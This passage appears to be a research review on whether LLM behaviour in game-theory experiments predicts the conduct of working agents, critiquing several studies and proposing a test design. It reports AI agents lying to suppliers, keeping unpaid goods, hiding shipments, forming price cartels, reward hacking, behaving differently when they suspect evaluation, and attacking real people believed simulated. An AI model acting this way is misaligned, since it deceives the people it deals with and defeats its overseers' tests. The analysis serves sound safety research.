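Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to a much richer setting in *You Only Align Once*. Their training game was a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members argue and then vote on their team's move. They fine-tuned Qwen3 14B on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi K2. Adding one trained member to four untrained ones raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. The rate was only 38% when the trained member could state its vote but not argue for it, so most of the increase came from persuasion.

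They then put the model, without further training, into Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. The agents remember past encounters, negotiate trades in ordinary language, and can break a deal after agreeing to it. Every agent received a prompt that made it an exploiter. Hsing and colleagues compared a population of untrained models with a population of trained ones:

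| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters ending in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age rather than starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |

This is the strongest evidence here that training on a game can affect behaviour in a setting with memory, negotiation and no payoff table. It doesn't show how a trained agent would fare among untrained exploiters, because every agent in the population had the same training. A trained agent might be easy to cheat, since the researchers had removed retaliatory reasoning from the training examples.

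The trained agents also largely ignored the selfish part of their prompt. That is good if the prompt is malicious, but the fine-tuning may have weakened their ability to follow instructions in general. Testing a population fine-tuned on unrelated conversations with the same prompt would help to rule out this possibility.

Each agent also had a moral identity score, from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism), which started at −0.8 and which the agent updated after encounters. The trained agents completed nine trades in ten, but their scores rose by an average of only 0.046. Hsing and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the training instilled a disposition that reshapes beliefs, but it is too small to be strong evidence of that. The result is also a reason to be cautious about questionnaires, because a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its description of itself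 barely changes.

### A comparison with insecure code

The best-known case of narrow training changing a model's behaviour broadly comes from coding, not games. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of unrelated test questions, such as recommending a hitman to someone unhappy with their husband, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

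Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intention the examples imply matters more than the code itself.

If the same is true of games, the story around a defection should matter as much as the move. Defecting in an abstract payoff table when the prompt asks for the most points resembles supplying insecure code on request, while cheating a friend who has kept a promise is closer to slipping in the flaw unasked. Researchers could train two copies of a model to make identical moves, one with each story, and compare their answers to unrelated questions. If the implied intention is what carries over, only the copy trained on the broken friendship should change much.

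Betley and colleagues also found more misaligned answers when the test questions were formatted like the training examples. Training on a game may likewise change a model's choices in another payoff table more than its behaviour in ordinary conversation, so tests that resemble the training could overstate how broad the change is.

Reinforcement learning may spread bad behaviour less readily than training on examples, because it reinforces answers the model already produces. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found that training 11 small models on their own answers gave them some protection, which disappeared when the answers came from elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat for reward in particular contexts without becoming broadly misaligned.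 However, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that exploitative strategies learned in four games with built-in loopholes sometimes generalised more widely.

Good behaviour can also carry over beyond training. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of alignment tests, including some in areas the training didn't cover. Those scenarios were much more varied than a single payoff table, which may have made it harder for the model to succeed with a narrow rule.

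### More training, and training on the work itself

Longer training on a game can reduce transfer to other games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on games in which some players hide their roles. Continuing beyond 180 training steps raised the win rate in the training games from 81.1% to 85.6%, but lowered it in unfamiliar games from 54.4% to 44.7%. Invalid moves in the unfamiliar games rose from 5.9% to 8.7%, and speech in the training games became more formulaic. The training did not change how much the models deceived others, but they made more accusations that nobody could disprove from the record of the game and fewer checkable factual claims.

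The reward also strongly affects what a model learns. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), trained agents became better at inferring hidden roles and predicting other players' decisions. They learned to influence those decisions when the reward specifically measured that influence.

None of these experiments tests a model trained on a social dilemma in ordinary work with real tools, such as managing a shared budget or fixing software alongside other agents. The closest studies train models on a simulation of the work itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. Misaligned behaviour increased, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. This shows how competitive rewards can affect a model's behaviour in the work it is trained for, but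 it doesn't show that training a model to defect in a payoff table would have the same effect. To test that, researchers would need to train one copy of a model to defect, a second to reciprocate and a third on an unrelated task, then give all three the same work and instructions.

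## Do game results predict what working agents do?

A model's play in games partly predicts how well a team of its copies works together, but there is little evidence yet that it predicts whether an agent will behave honestly or safely. The most direct test is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, by Shivani Kumar, Adarsh Bharathwaj and David Jurgens of the University of Michigan. They scored 41 open models in six games, then ran 17,388 trials in which teams of the same models analysed data. They conclude that a cooperative disposition is a measurable property of a model, distinct from its general ability, but their results support a narrower claim.

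### From six games to a science report

In the games, ten copies of a model played in two groups of five, and the researchers recorded one average per game, such as how much the model took from a shared resource. For the work, they arranged copies of the model into four teams of two or three agents, one each to prepare the data, build a statistical model, evaluate it and write the report. Agents could pass on documents, send messages and ask another team to redo its work. All except the writers could also run code.

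The data sets were artificial, so the researchers knew what a correct report should contain. In the ecology task, for example, a good report would describe how the species interacted and when the ecosystem had shifted. All four teams shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10, which paid for every piece of text they read or wrote. The researchers warned in the prompt that the project would fail if the money ran out before the report was complete.

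GPT-5.4 mini then graded the reports from 1 to 5 on three measures, which the analysis puts on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is how many of seven standard sections have real content.
- Quality covers the methods, the statistics and the use of other teams' work.
- Accuracy is how well the findings match the known facts about the data.

A second AI judge mostly agreed with the first on quality and completeness (correlations of 0.88 and 0.83) but less on accuracy (0.59). When two human experts graded 50 reports, GPT-5.4 mini's grades differed from theirs by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on average. Errors of that size largely cancel out over thousands of reports, unless the judge favours the writing style of particular models. Average accuracy was only 0.255, so most reports got little right.

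### The O-ring game

The game that predicted the reports most consistently takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Ten players in two teams share a pool of 200 units. Each takes between 0 and 10 units to work with and pays 1 point per unit. A player's quality is the number of units taken divided by 10, and a team produces

1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (its five members' qualities multiplied together).

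If both teams produce at least 50, every player gets 20 points. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Because the qualities multiply, one player who takes nothing reduces the whole team's production to zero. If all ten players make the same choice, the results are:

| Units each player takes | Share of pool left | Each team's production | Points per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 75% | 23 | −5 |
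| 6 | 70% | 54 | 14 |
| 8 | 60% | 197 | 12 |
| 10 | 50% | 500 | 10 |

The best joint choice is 6. Taking more wastes points and can hurt the other team. If all members of one team take 10 and all members of the other take 6, the second team produces only 47 and everyone fails.

When everyone else takes 6, a selfish player should also take 6, because taking less makes both teams fail. The game therefore resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma. Playing it well requires arithmetic and some trust in the other players, but doesn't require being willing to give up points for them.

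### What went with better reports

Kumar and colleagues estimated how the reports changed with a model's average in each game, after allowing for model size, three capability benchmarks and the conditions of the task. The table gives the change in each score when a model's average is one standard deviation higher:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking units in the O-ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
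| Effort, where the least effort sets the result | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributing to avert a disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Contributing to the group's public good | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Taking from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking from a shared resource, with punishment | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Models that took more in the O-ring game wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports. For every other game, the association between play and report scores was positive on some measures and negative on others. The abstract states that models which coordinate well in games write better reports on all three measures, but models that put in more effort in the coordination game wrote less complete and lower-quality reports. Models that contributed more to the public good, the most familiar test of cooperation here, wrote less accurate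 and less complete reports.

Even the O-ring result is hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues write that models which "withdraw from multiplicative team production" perform worse, as if withdrawing meant dropping out. But in the game, players contribute by withdrawing units at their own expense. The regression also fits a straight line, although the best choice, 6, is in the middle of the range. If most models withdrew more than 6, the coefficient means that more wasteful models wrote worse reports. If most withdrew less, it means that models whose teams came closer to succeeding wrote worse reports. Scoring each model by its distance from 6 would remove this ambiguity.

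The two resource games have a different problem. They have the same extraction rule and differ only in whether players can afterwards pay to punish members of their own group, yet their coefficients for quality are +0.651 and −0.520. Opposite effects of this size are typical when two predictors are too similar for a regression to separate. A model one standard deviation higher in both games would have a quality score only 0.131 higher. When the researchers estimated the game scores without the report data as a robustness check, the coefficients shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, but their sum hardly changed, at 0.157. The researchers suggest that the contrast reveals how sensitive a model is to punishment, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference that may come from the method.

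### Forty-one models, not 3,473 observations

The regression uses 3,473 observations from 41 models. Each observation is one model working under one set of conditions. A model has about 85 observations on average, all with the same game scores, so only 41 sets of game scores can help explain the reports. Running one model another hundred times would measure its reports more precisely but would not add a new model to the comparison.

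A regression can allow for this by giving each model its own error term, which accounts for factors outside the analysis that make that model's reports better or worse. Kumar and colleagues included such terms when they analysed play in the games, but not when they analysed the reports. Their analysis of the reports therefore treats 85 reports from one model as 85 independent pieces of evidence, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

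A standard approximation gives a sense of how much too narrow. Let *m* be the number of observations per model and ρ the share of the unexplained variation that lies between models. The intervals should then be wider by a factor of about

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With *m* = 85, a ρ of 0.1 makes the intervals about three times as wide, and a ρ of 0.3 about five times. Tripling the interval makes the link between effort and accuracy indistinguishable from zero. The O-ring game's links with quality and completeness would remain distinguishable from zero even with intervals five times as wide, but its link with accuracy would not.

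The correction is still too small. The 41 models come from only twelve families, and some are the same model with reasoning switched on or off. The number of conditions per model ranged from 6 to 179, and some of the most capable models had among the fewest. The regression estimates effects for six game scores and five measures of size and ability, which is a lot for so few models. The researchers also fitted and assessed the regression on the same models, whereas Za and colleagues scored their forecasts on choices they had held back.

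Kumar and colleagues claim only an association, and acknowledge that some unmeasured ability could drive both kinds of result. That possibility is worth taking seriously. If the small models that chose high numbers in other games did the same in the O-ring game, taking too much would be a sign that they weren't following the rules, and models that can't follow rules also write bad reports.

### Was the work a test of cooperation?

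The shared budget was meant to create conflict between teams, but money was rarely short. At the prices the researchers charged, a run with the median token counts cost about 15 cents. Only two of the 41 models averaged more than 50 cents a run, the smallest budget, and none averaged as much as 80. Raising the budget made no clear difference to any of the three scores. All the agents also had the same goal, so none stood to gain by letting the others down.

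Two further results count against cooperation as the link. Models that cooperated more in the games did not use significantly more cooperative wording in their team discussions, in any of nine categories. This analysis used a single figure per model, which avoided the problem of repeated observations. The researchers also prompted the models to consider what others were thinking. In the games, this moved play slightly towards the best joint outcome. At work, it raised completeness by 0.023 and left accuracy and quality unchanged. Because the shift in the games was small, a small effect at work would be easy to miss, but an experiment like this is better evidence about causes than a correlation between models.

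The practical advantage of the games is that they are quick to run. A full set of six takes 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task. About 20 repetitions give a stable score, but they take as long as three runs of the science task, and a company with one particular job in mind might learn more from those three runs. The games would be more useful if one set of scores predicted behaviour in many different jobs.

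Team performance also doesn't measure safety. None of the three scores would fall if an agent lied to a data supplier or overspent another department's budget but still wrote an excellent report.

### What working agents face that players do not

A working agent acts for a principal, a person or company whose instructions can outweigh the model's default behaviour, as persona prompts did in the AI race game. People may also tell an agent to behave worse than they would themselves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites evidence that dishonesty increases when people delegate to AI agents.

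Agents with tools can take actions that have no equivalent in a game with a fixed payoff table, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The AI testing company Andon Labs gives models $500 and a simulated vending machine, and asks them to make as much money as they can in a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had never paid for. To separate lies from mistakes, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

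In long tasks, one choice can also become a habit. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers and wrote this into its notes as a policy. An agent that later reads such a note may follow it without reconsidering. In a ten-round game, by contrast, the model usually sees the payoffs and the full history each time it chooses.

Finally, nobody tells a working agent what each outcome is worth, or that it is in a dilemma. Even the realistic stories in Cobben and colleagues' GT-HarmBench ended with a choice between two named moves. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that toy games are weak evidence about deployment partly for this reason. The classic games also appear in training data, and a model may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing a goal, which would give false reassurance about more capable successors. Tilli's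 view that current agents are not very strategic is out of date, as the vending machine results show, but this strengthens the worry that older results give false reassurance.

### Suspecting a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test than when it believes its actions have consequences, and a payoff table with two lettered options looks like a test. Newer models often consider whether they are being tested, even in realistic settings. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), which drew on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

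A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where its behaviour did change. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, an AI judge connected awareness of a test to a specific choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little about how large the effect is or whether it makes the behaviour better or worse.

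A model might cooperate because it thinks someone is grading it, or behave worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. The second problem has already appeared outside games. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a security evaluation in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

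This means that researchers can't dismiss a low cooperation rate just because the model knew it was only a game, or take a high rate at face value. The useful measurement is whether play changes as the signs of a test become weaker while the incentives stay the same.

### When cooperation is the harm

Game scores usually count cooperation as good because the two players are the only people in the game. Outside the game, companies that cooperate on prices harm their customers. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative model in Affonso's games. Futurism reported that it also formed a price-fixing cartel when it ran a vending machine alongside other models' machines. One model in two settings can't establish a pattern, but the results are compatible, since a player that looks for arrangements that benefit both sides may also form cartels.

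A later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 turned into a prisoner's dilemma. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). They were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

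Suppose there are 300 customers and each buys from the cheapest machine. If all three sellers keep to $2.15, each earns $65. If one drops to $2.14, it earns $192 and the others earn nothing. Sol's move would count as a defection in a game, and it broke a promise. But a price war would have benefited customers, who would have paid up to 65 cents more a bottle if the sellers had cooperated perfectly.

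The conditions that sustain cooperation in repeated games also sustain high prices. Suppose *n* sellers share a profit equally, and a seller who undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which prices fall to cost for good. The threshold from the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes 1 − 1/*n*, so for high prices to last, the chance of another round must be at least 67% with three sellers, 75% with four and 80% with five. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found a matching pattern among language models told to value future profits, whose prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Models told to care little about the future priced competitively. High prices also failed to last when language models faced sellers that used a simpler trial-and-error learning algorithm.

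Language models can collude on prices without being told to. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews, models told only to run a business set prices above the competitive level, and small changes to the prompt altered how far above. The models seemed to avoid price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. In a prisoner's dilemma, such restraint would count as successful reciprocity. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found that oversight could reduce collusion, but that sellers under urgent pressure could still keep coordinating their prices.

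Agents can also cooperate against outsiders in ways unrelated to prices. In August 2026, the evaluator METR found that OpenAI agents had coordinated in an unsanctioned attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also discusses this incident.

A model's successor can behave better in one kind of dilemma while still behaving badly in other ways. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its contests. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers and refused customers refunds. Opus 5.5 played only four contests, against different rivals, which may account for some of the change. Still, a single cooperativeness score would not have described either model well.

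### A test that could settle the question

Tilli suggests measuring specific properties of agents, such as whether they keep commitments that put them at a disadvantage, and then using complex scenarios to test predictions based on those measurements. This would reverse the usual practice of watching a scenario and explaining the result afterwards, and it needs no new technology.

Researchers would start with games that separate kinds of cooperation which the prisoner's dilemma runs together. Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and add a bystander who loses 4 points for every cooperative move. Mutual cooperation now leaves the three of them with −2 points in total, and mutual defection leaves them with 2. Playing this game and the ordinary one, each once, distinguishes three sorts of player:

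| What the player cares about | Ordinary game | Game with a bystander | Prediction for a pricing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own points | Defect | Defect | Joins a cartel if it pays, and breaks it if that pays more |
| Both players' points | Cooperate | Cooperate | Joins a cartel and keeps to it |
| Everyone's points | Cooperate | Defect | Refuses |

Every model should play against the same scripted partners, see neutral labels in varying order, and answer a few comprehension questions. The researchers should also check that the scores stay similar when the wording changes. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a statistic for this, based on how well a model's choices under one description of a game predict held-out choices under another.

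Next, they would publish a forecast for each model before any agent starts work, as GENSTRAT did for playing strength. The forecast should name acts that a grader can recognise, such as joining a cartel, breaking an agreement or lying to a supplier by Andon Labs' definition. It should be compared with forecasts from general ability benchmarks, from the average model, and from two or three direct trials of the work, because the games improve prediction only if they beat these alternatives.

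A separate group would then build and run the work tasks without seeing the game scores. The tasks would include some where cooperating helps everyone and some where it harms outsiders. Some versions of each task would look more like a test than others, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its written reasoning for suspicion is not enough. Graders would read the transcripts with the models' names removed.

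The analysis should treat each model as one observation. The researchers would then need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between game scores and conduct, and about 85 if the true correlation were 0.3, which is more than most laboratories could test. A simulated year of Andon Labs' vending business cost $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with the larger GPT-6 Astra, so six runs each for 29 models might cost between $18,000 and $141,000. Shorter tasks would be cheaper but would miss habits that build up over time.

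Each agent should also do the work under at least two sets of instructions, such as to maximise profit, and to maximise profit within competition law. If the game scores predict conduct under both, they reflect something about the model that a company could use in deciding how to deploy it. If they predict conduct under only one, the company would do better to test the agent with the instructions it will have when deployed.
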